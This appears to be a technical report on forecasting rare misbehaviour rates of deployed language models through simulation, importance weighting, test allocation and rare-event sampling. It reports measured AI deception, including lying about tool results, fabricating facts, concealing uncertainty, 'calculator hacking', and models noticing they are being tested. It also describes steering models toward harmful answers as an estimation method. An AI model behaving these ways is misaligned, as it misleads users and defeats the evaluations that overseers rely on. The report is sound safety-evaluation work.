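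The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, graphic violence and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. In one of the nine, the model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

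The table gives eight of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts. The last column divides the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate, per 100,000 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
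| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim. The best forecast in the table was for lying about tools, because the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The worst was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

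Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because a behaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. The simulation was more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the study's registered measure of accuracy was no better. It was most useful where behaviour had changed. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine.

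The simulation also did better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts selected because they made earlier models misbehave. For each type of disallowed content, the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' results on these prompts to their actual failure rates, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. For help with non-violent crime, this forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation's was 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation was closer for six of nine types of content. Across three releases, it also predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts. The team corrected the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the comparison of rates as confirmatory.

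Some of the simulation's errors recurred from one release to the next. Its harassment forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 39, 29 and 37 per 100,000, and the actual rates were 70, 56 and 63. An evaluator who had scaled up the third forecast by the average shortfall in the first two would have got 68. This correction would not have worked for sexual content, where the forecast was about 20 percent too high for GPT-5.1 and less than half the actual rate for GPT-5.2.

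### What caused the errors

A forecast of this kind can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Williams and colleagues separated the two with the test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own deployment. Write r(old) for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(new) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(actual) for its rate in production. Then

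$$\frac{r(\text{old})}{r(\text{actual})}=\frac{r(\text{old})}{r(\text{new})}\times\frac{r(\text{new})}{r(\text{actual})}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from the changed mix of conversations. The second is the error from the test environment, since the conversations are the right ones and only the conditions differ. The two errors can partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

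With a perfect test environment, the changed mix of conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold for any behaviour. The environment was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, where the forecast was about 21 times too low (1.7/35.2, or 0.048, of the actual rate). If the changed mix accounted for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must have accounted for at least eight. This means that even on the right conversations, the simulated GPT-5.4 hacked the calculator no more than about an eighth as often as the real one.

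Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to three or four failures in 200,000 conversations, while the actual rate would have produced about 70.

Perfect importance weights could therefore have raised the forecast for calculator hacking from 1.7 to at most about 4.3 per 100,000, still far below 35.2. Weights correct only the first factor, since they assume equal failure rates within each context. An evaluator looking only at the weights would have had no warning, because nothing was wrong with the mix. Rerunning the model on its own traffic and comparing the results with production revealed the problem.

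Even the first factor would have been hard to correct before the release. The weights would need GPT-5.4's traffic mix, which did not exist yet, so an evaluator would have had to forecast that too. The 2.5-fold limit also comes from favourable conditions, since both sets of conversations were real ChatGPT traffic from successive releases. Hand-written tests could differ from deployment much more.

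The team suspects that most of the environment error came from generating replies with different software than in production, and says it has since fixed this. Agents pose a harder problem, because their tools read and change files, websites and other systems outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. The imitator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had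 all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In this set-up, GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates were similar to those in the employees' real traffic. Better simulation can apparently reduce an error that weighting cannot correct, though this test used only runs for which OpenAI had the complete code.

### Forecasts from old public chats

Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's traffic, so both studies also used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their chats released. The researchers drew about 100,000 of the conversations at random and had newer models rewrite the last reply.

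In the paper, which tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. In 63.9 percent of cases, forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but averages can hide large misses. The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 from production data have a geometric mean error of about 1.75, even though one of them was off by a factor of 21.

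Sheahan and Carroll added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and used 19 behaviours, so some of their figures differ from the paper's. In their analysis, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. With that margin, an estimate of 50 per 100,000 would be compatible with an actual rate anywhere from about 5 to 550 per 100,000.

The forecasts were worst for six behaviours that the post describes as most relevant to agentic work: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few very large errors can dominate a comparison of raw errors, which may explain why the post reports an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six.

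Sheahan and Carroll attribute the poor results to contexts that WildChat mostly lacks, such as long tasks with tools. About 67 percent of their sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting. Reweighting could correct for the length of ordinary chats, because about a third of the sample is longer, but it could do little for long tool-using sessions if the data contain almost none. Collecting more conversations from the same source would not fill that gap.

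But missing contexts probably explain only part of the error. Forecasts for two of the six behaviours, calculator hacking and fabricated facts, also had large errors when they were based on recent production data. On WildChat, however, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in deployment, so old chats can still expose a new kind of failure if the model has the relevant tool.

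### Limits of the two comparisons

In both studies, the "actual rate" of misbehavior is the rate that an automated grader reported on real traffic. The same grader judged the simulated replies, so if it makes errors equally often on both, the forecasts could match the production rates well even if both rates are wrong.

False alarms are the main danger when failures are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse this for a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. If θ is the true rate, s the share of true violations that the grader catches and a the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

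$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = s\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives a standard correction:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_{\text{measured}}-a}{s-a}$$

Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000, and the grader catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 28 per 100,000, made up of 18 real failures and 10 false alarms. Missed failures lower the measured rate only in proportion to the true rate, but false alarms add a fixed amount that can be many times the true rate.

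Importance weights can make a single false alarm distort the estimate more. In the worked example, if a person reviewed the one failure among supervised agents and found the grader wrong, the estimate would fall from 47 to 17 per 100,000. At Pinterest, when the measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues have experts review the flagged items that influence the estimate most before accepting the change as real. An evaluator with 20 failures can have people check every one. Finding failures that the grader missed would require a separate check of replies it passed.

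Some of OpenAI's graders also use the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. In the paper's WildChat test, withholding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the longer comparison by Sheahan and Carroll, the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

The ChatGPT sample left out some kinds of traffic, such as conversations with file attachments. The same filters applied to the forecasts and the production measurements, so the main results do not test how well the method works for the excluded traffic. All the models with known production rates came from OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll also graded replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic,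 their ranking matched Petri's almost perfectly. However, neither ranking was tested against the other companies' real failure rates.

These behaviours are common compared with catastrophic failures. The rarest in the GPT-5.4 results occurred about twice per 100,000 replies. The team also searched GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, but it could rule out only those more common than about 3 per 100,000, and only by assuming that its search finds any kind that appears at least ten times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that small evaluations can miss deployment failures even when their mix of queries matches deployment exactly, because deployment involves so many more queries.

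### Direct trials of weighting

The clearest test of weighting alone comes from sound recognition. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026), Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues used 1,620 labelled ten-second recordings of 15 kinds of scene. They treated the full set as deployment traffic and simulated an evaluator who could label only between 50 and 1,550 of the recordings. Because they knew the classifier's true accuracy on the full set, they could check whether the weighted estimates matched it.

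They chose the labelled recordings in five ways and repeated each experiment 500 times. They estimated the weights in three ways, all from the classifier's internal representation of the sound. One was the logistic-regression method described earlier. The other two compared the density of the full set around each recording with that of the labelled subset, using either smoothed density curves or distances to the nearest neighbours. All three used the self-normalised estimate.

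| How the researchers chose recordings to label | Effect of weighting on the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|
| At random | Little to correct, and the two density methods slightly overshot with few labels |
| As different from one another as possible | Logistic regression came close to the true accuracy with up to 300 labels, and the density methods corrected less |
| As different as possible, favouring typical recordings | Much the same |
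| One central recording from each cluster | Logistic regression overshot badly, and the density methods came close |
| Those the classifier was least sure of | No method removed the bias |

The paper concludes that weighting substantially improves reliability, but its results support a narrower claim. The best method for one selection rule was the worst for another, and an evaluator without the true answer could not tell which method to trust. The average improvement is also hard to quantify because the paper presents its results as curves, with no table of errors.

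The failure in the last row probably occurred because the labeled subset contained no easy recordings. If the evaluator always labels the recordings with the least certain classifications first, a small subset will include only hard ones, and reweighting those cannot make up for the missing easy ones. AI evaluators create the same gap when they keep only prompts on which a model fails.

This was also easier than estimating a rare failure rate. The labelled recordings came from the deployment set, so the classifier behaved the same way on both. The quantity being estimated was ordinary accuracy, for which even 50 labels include plenty of successes and failures.

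*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested weighting on ratings of chatbot replies. One experiment, with 1,000 conversations from the PRISM dataset, estimated the average helpfulness of unguided conversations from ratings of ones in which users had been asked to raise controversial topics. The other, with 300 conversations from DICES, a set of chats rated for harmfulness, used ratings of conversations with only one kind of harm to try to predict ratings of those with several. The researchers also varied who the raters were and how often they dropped out. The experiments were partly simulated, with GPT-5 supplying the "human" ratings for PRISM.

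The table gives the average absolute error of each method.

| Method | PRISM, on a scale of 1 to 100 | DICES, on a scale of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no correction | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0.17 |
| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Weights and outcome model, standard weights | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Weights and outcome model, directly learned weights | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Weights alone did worse than no correction on both datasets, although they helped on a third, fully artificial one. On PRISM, the error was nearly 20 times as large as with no correction. Random scatter cannot explain this, because the 95 percent intervals were only 2.6 points wide on average and never contained the true value. A more likely cause is that the weights were wrong by a roughly constant factor. The method divided by the number of ratings, so an error like this would scale the estimate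 by the same factor. If the average rating were 75, weights that were a third too small would lower it by 25 points. A self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead, so the factor would cancel.

The best method combined the weights with a model that predicts ratings, in the doubly robust form described in the section on trimming. It also learned the weights differently. Leaving aside raters who drop out, it looks for the function b(x) that minimises

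$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[b(x)^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[b(x)\right]$$

Since the deployment average of b equals the test average of wb, this is the same as

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[(b(x)-w(x))^2\right]-\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[w(x)^2\right]$$

The second term does not depend on b, so the minimum is at the true weight. The evaluator never divides one estimated probability by another, a step that turns small classifier errors into large weight errors. With this method, 95 percent intervals contained the true average 93 percent of the time on PRISM and 86 percent on DICES.

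The improvement depended partly on an outcome model that had plenty of data, because every reply has a rating. A model of rare failures would have far fewer failures to learn from. The combination can also fail when the two distributions barely overlap. In a toy simulation in *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logged data, almost all the sampled weights were close to zero once the distributions were far enough apart, so the weighted correction had almost no effect.

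The longest-running use of weighting for rare events does not require estimating the weights. Dobi and colleagues describe a Pinterest system that has sampled content every day for over a year. It favours items that many people saw and that a risk model scores as high-risk, then divides each result by the selection probability that the company set. A small constant in the formula keeps that probability above zero for every item in the pool, so positivity holds by design. The system measures users' posts, not AI failures, and outsiders cannot check its accuracy because the true rates are confidential.

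For language models, no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have reweighted test contexts to match real usage and then checked the result against a failure rate in deployment. The nearest studies weight something else or stop before the check:

- Zhang and colleagues tested only their estimates for separate groups of questions, not their deployment-weighted score.
- *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) reweights rewritten questions to restore the original benchmark's mix of difficulty, which need not resemble real use.
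- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to the original. It can estimate harm rates of about 10 per 100,000 from 500 samples, but for one given query at a time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also works with a fixed input.
- Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, do use real usage data, but to weight models. They tested how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power between people or countries, and weighted each model by its share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. One model received 40 percent of the weight, leaving the equivalent of 5.3 equally weighted models.

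Williams and colleagues mention deliberately sampling more of the conversations likely to produce misbehaviour, and then correcting for it, only as future work.

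## Collecting new tests where weights are large or missing

If an evaluator can still run tests, adding them in the strata with large weights is better than trimming the weights. The failure among supervised agents (stratum D) has a weight of 30 only because D received 500 of the 100,000 tests. If the observed failure rates are the true ones, 5,000 more tests in D would cut the standard error for strata A to D from 30 to about 10 per 100,000, while 5,000 more short chats would leave the standard error at 30.

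### Dividing a test budget

Suppose the evaluator decides in advance how many tests to run in each stratum. Write p_s for a stratum's share of traffic, f_s for its failure rate and n_s for its number of tests. When failures are rare, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)\approx\sum_s\frac{p_s^2 f_s}{n_s}$$

One more test in stratum s reduces this variance by about p_s²f_s/n_s². In the worked example, one more test of a supervised agent reduces it about 43,000 times as much as one more short chat. Moving tests from one stratum to another stops helping only when this reduction is the same everywhere, which happens when

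$$n_s\;\propto\;p_s\sqrt{f_s}$$

This is the *Neyman allocation*, which *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies it to evaluations of machine learning models. It notes that when the variances are known, adding tests one at a time, each where it helps most, gives the best division of tests at every budget.

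| Stratum (constructed data) | Tests so far | Best division of 100,000 tests | New weight | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short chat | 60,000 | 21,280 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| B: coding help | 30,000 | 23,310 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| C: long documents | 9,500 | 18,550 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| D: supervised agents | 500 | 36,860 | 0.4 | 73.7 |

Supervised agents now get 37 percent of the tests, and the standard error falls to 5.8 per 100,000. If failures occurred in the expected numbers, the Fay–Feuer interval would run from 36 to 61, compared with 7 to 180 before. Under this rule a stratum's weight is proportional to 1/√f_s, so short chats, which fail least, have the largest weight, and it is only 1.4.

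Agent tests usually cost more than short chats. If each test in stratum s costs c_s and the total budget is fixed, the same argument gives n_s proportional to p_s√(f_s/c_s). Even if a supervised-agent test cost 25 times as much as any other, D would get about 10 percent of the tests, roughly 20 times its share in the worked example.

### What a wrong guess costs

The rule uses the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so the evaluator has to guess them or run a pilot first. Only their relative sizes matter, and the square root softens errors. If the evaluator gives stratum s a share a_s of the tests when the best share is a_s*, the variance is larger than the minimum by a factor of

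$$1+\sum_s\frac{(a_s-a_s^*)^2}{a_s}$$

*When and How to Pilot* (2026) gives the two-group version of this result and points out that a given mistake does the most harm when one group gets hardly any tests. The table shows the same pattern for the worked example.

| How the evaluator divides 100,000 tests | Share for D | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 0.5% | 30 |
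| Best rule, with D's rate guessed 100 times too low | 6% | 9.8 |
| Best rule, with D's rate guessed 10 times too low | 16% | 6.7 |
| In proportion to traffic | 16% | 6.6 |
| Equal numbers in all four strata | 25% | 6.0 |
| Best rule, with correct rates | 37% | 5.8 |
| Best rule, with D's rate guessed 10 times too high | 65% | 6.7 |
| Best rule, with D's rate guessed 100 times too high | 85% | 9.8 |

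Nearly all of the improvement comes from no longer neglecting D. An equal split does almost as well as the best one and requires no guesses about failure rates, so it suits an evaluation that measures many behaviours, each with its own pattern of failure rates. Failure rates from an earlier model may also be accurate enough for choosing a split. For the eight behaviours tabulated in the previous section, GPT-5.2's rate differed from GPT-5.4's by at most a factor of about five.

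The gains are much smaller where no group was initially neglected. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divides the questions of a general-knowledge test into strata. Equal and proportional allocation across these strata still left about 91 percent of the mean squared error of plain random sampling.

A guess of zero is dangerous because the rule would then give D no further tests. A pilot of 500 tests in D could lead to that guess, since it has a 37 percent chance of finding no failure, the same as the original evaluation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes this kind of two-step procedure, with a pilot followed by a main round, and treats each test question as its own stratum. Its formula assigns no tests in the main round to a question that shows no variation in the pilot.

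Cai and Rafi studied small pilots in experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, the estimated Neyman allocation did worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. Heavy-tailed outcomes need larger pilots, and rare failures are an extreme case. Kurtosis, the standard measure of tail weight, is 3 for a normal distribution but about 500 for a failure that occurs 200 times per 100,000.

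*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against a misleading pilot by setting a floor under each stratum's estimated variance and a minimum number of tests. The rule can also use upper confidence limits instead of the observed rates to guard against this. With the exact limits given earlier, D would get 43 percent of the tests even after a pilot with no failures in D. If the true rates were those in the worked example, the estimate's variance under this division would be only 2 percent above the minimum.

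### Mixing in deployment traffic

Stratified allocation helps only with the strata that the evaluator thought of. A fixed share of tests drawn at random from deployment traffic also protects against large weights in contexts that nobody singled out. Suppose a share a of the tests comes from deployment, p(x), and the rest from the evaluator's own source, q₀(x). The combined test probability is a·p(x) + (1 − a)·q₀(x), which is at least a·p(x). Therefore

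$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{a\,p(x)+(1-a)\,q_0(x)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{a}$$

With a share of 10 percent, no weight can exceed 10. The evaluator has to use this combined weight for every test, whichever source it came from.

In the worked example, replacing 10,000 of the 100,000 tests with random deployment contexts would raise the number of supervised agents from 500 to about 1,950 and lower their weight to 7.7. The standard error for strata A to D would fall to about 16. The sample would also include about 600 unattended agents (stratum E), each with a weight of 10, so every part of current traffic would be represented in the tests.

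The limit on the weights also limits the variance, which can be no larger than if the evaluator had kept only the deployment tests, even if the extra tests are badly chosen.

Mixing also reduces the effect of classifier errors. In an earlier table, the classifier estimated a weight of 999 for a context whose true weight was 99. After mixing in 10 percent deployment traffic, the correct weight is 9.2 and the estimate is 9.9, so the error falls from about tenfold to 8 percent.

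The guarantee holds only if the deployment sample is random. Logs that leave out business customers or conversations with attachments cap the weights only for the traffic they include. Before a release, the logs also come from people using an older model.

### Direct tests of an untested stratum

Without any tests, unattended agents could contribute up to 6,000 failures per 100,000. Suppose the evaluator runs n independent tests of such agents and sees no failure. If their failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper limit for r:

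$$r_{\max}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 1,800 tests and no failures, the limit on r is 167 per 100,000. Multiplying by 6 percent of traffic gives a contribution of at most 10 per 100,000. The first few tests do most of the work, since even 300 tests without a failure would bring the limit down from 6,000 to 60. (The stratum limits given earlier allow 2.5 percent error on each side, which replaces the 3 with 3.7 and the 10 with 12.)

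The evaluator should plan for some failures. If unattended agents fail as often as supervised ones, at 200 per 100,000, then 1,800 tests will produce 3.6 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 3 percent. With four failures, the estimated contribution would be 13 per 100,000 and its upper limit about 31, which is still far tighter than the worst-case bound. If unattended agents failed at 2,000 per 100,000, the tests would find about 36 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 17 percent.

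The allocation rule can include the new stratum once the evaluator guesses a value for r. Unattended agents get 13 percent of all tests if the guess is 200 per 100,000, and 32 percent if it is 2,000 per 100,000.

The tests also have to resemble what people ask unattended agents to do. Running 1,800 variations of one easy task would satisfy the formula but provide little evidence about the stratum. The evaluator needs simulated tools, like those Williams and colleagues built for coding agents.

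### Rare contexts and rare responses

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can arise in different ways. If one context in 10,000 always causes a failure, the evaluator has to find that context. If the system instead fails once in 10,000 replies to every context, the evaluator can test any context but needs many replies.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

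Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare contexts by starting with random prompts and keeping the ones that produce the most severe behaviour. They then look for worse prompts near those and repeat. They estimate the event's probability by multiplying the proportions kept in each round, so with four rounds that each keep a tenth, they can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers.

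However, these are probabilities under an artificial distribution, in which random numbers select the words of each prompt. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. Converting them would require importance weights, but strings of randomly selected words overlap little with real requests.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also study rare inputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in small models that always pick the most likely word. For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event, and so estimated the probability as zero. Which of the other methods did best depended on how errors were penalized. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but one that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized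 much more heavily.

### Sampling from an altered model

For rare responses to a fixed context, the evaluator can make failures common by altering the model and then correct for the alteration. Write p(z | x) for the probability that the original model gives reply z in context x, and q(z | x) for the altered model's probability. Each failed reply gets the weight

$$w(z)=\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}$$

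and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies. This is the plain estimate from the first section, applied to replies instead of contexts. One difficulty disappears, because the evaluator can run both models and calculate the two probabilities exactly, with no need for a classifier.

Unstable weights can still return if the altered model favours some kinds of failure over others. Let r be the share of its replies that fail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives the relative variance for N replies as

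$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)$$

Here χ² measures how differently the two models divide probability among the possible failures. It is zero if the altered model makes every failure more likely by the same factor. Raising r helps only if χ² stays small.

Suppose an agent can delete a user's files by two routes that are equally likely under the original model. The altered model takes the first route in half of its runs and the second in only 1 run in 10,000. In 90 percent of evaluations with 1,000 runs, the second route never appears. The estimate is then half the true probability, with an apparent relative error of about 3 percent. In most of the remaining evaluations, the second route appears once, which raises the estimate to about 5.5 times the true value. This problem is called *under-coverage*. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that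 an evaluator cannot rule it out from the observed weights.

#### Results with altered models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. To limit the weights, it mixes some of the original model's probabilities back in at every word. This resembles mixing in deployment traffic, but the limit of 1/a applies to each word's weight, so the limit for a reply of n words is (1/a)^n. The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

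The same study shows why an estimate for one context is weak evidence about others. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but 19 percent for one of the rewordings.

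*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* addresses much rarer events. Its method retrains part of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original. The method adjusts the penalty using the effective sample size of the weights, increasing it when that size falls below a target. Once at least a tenth of the samples contain the event, the method uses only those samples for this adjustment. In this report's terms, it then tracks the effective number of failures as a share of the failures observed.

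The researchers tested 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For most events, they used the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate its true probability very accurately. For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in outputs of 50 word pieces, about 1,100 samples put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. Including the computing used for retraining, the method reduced computing more than 800-fold for events in this range.

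These gains do not carry over to more common failures. For three words that had to appear in a given order, the method saved computing only when the probability was about 3 per 100,000 or lower. At 10 per 100,000, it used more than twice as much computing as direct sampling. Most of the failure rates in the worked example are higher than that. The tests also used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers say that realistic failures with verifiable probabilities are hard to find.

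### Splitting promising replies

*Weighted ensemble* sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulation, does not change the model. It generates many replies in parallel and periodically groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. Replies that seem more likely to fail get more continuations and the others get fewer, with weights adjusted so that each group's total stays the same. For example, a reply with a weight of 1/1,000 might become ten copies with weights of 1/10,000. The final estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but poor grouping can make it less precise than direct sampling.

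In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text at a rate of 1.24 per 100,000. Over 40 runs, the average estimates from three versions of the method were within 1 to 4 percent of this rate, while two methods that sample from altered distributions were off by 10.5 and 34.7 percent. The difference is less certain than these averages suggest, because individual estimates from the best version had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, so even its 40-run average was uncertain by about 25 percent. The reference rate was also uncertain, since it rested on only about 13 failures in a million samples. The efficiency gain of about twofold over direct sampling is a better summary.

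The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the evaluator later broadens the definition of failure. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 per 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1 to 14 percent, while those from the altered distributions were about 60 percent too low. The altered distributions had concentrated on the original kind of failure and rarely produced the newly included kind.

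### Extrapolating to more queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* takes a different approach, extrapolating from the worst queries in a small test to the worst ones in a larger deployment. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

$$-\log\bigl(-\log Q(n)\bigr)\approx \beta_0+\beta_1\log n$$

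They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. If one query in 100 had a probability above 1 percent and one in 1,000 had a probability above 3 percent, the extended line would predict that one in 100,000 had a probability above about 13 percent.

The researchers tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 percent of the time. Such forecasts help in judging whether any user is likely to succeed, but they do not give the average failure rate.

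The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not study what happens when the distributions differ. In the worked example, 1,000 tests would include about five supervised agents. Extrapolating from them to 100,000 queries would assume about 500 supervised agents, but the same amount of real traffic would contain 15,000, plus 6,000 unattended agents, a type absent from the tests.

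### Contexts that are not available to sample

None of these methods can sample contexts that do not exist yet. If a developer gives an agent a payment tool, the evaluator can write tests for the tool and apply the rule of three, but until release can only guess the tool's share of traffic and the tasks people will use it for. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests small beta tests as a source of realistic queries, but notes that they do not capture later changes, such as people using a model in new settings or attackers adapting to it.

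Outside evaluators cannot mix a random sample of deployment traffic into their tests because that traffic is private, and public collections such as WildChat contain few of the long tool-using sessions that matter most here. Evaluators also need access to a model's weights to alter its activations or retrain it, and developers of the leading commercial models rarely share them.

A developer could publish the share of traffic in each stratum without releasing any conversations. Outsiders could then divide their own tests correctly among the strata and weight the results to match. They would still have to write the contexts within each stratum themselves, and could not check how closely these resemble what users ask.
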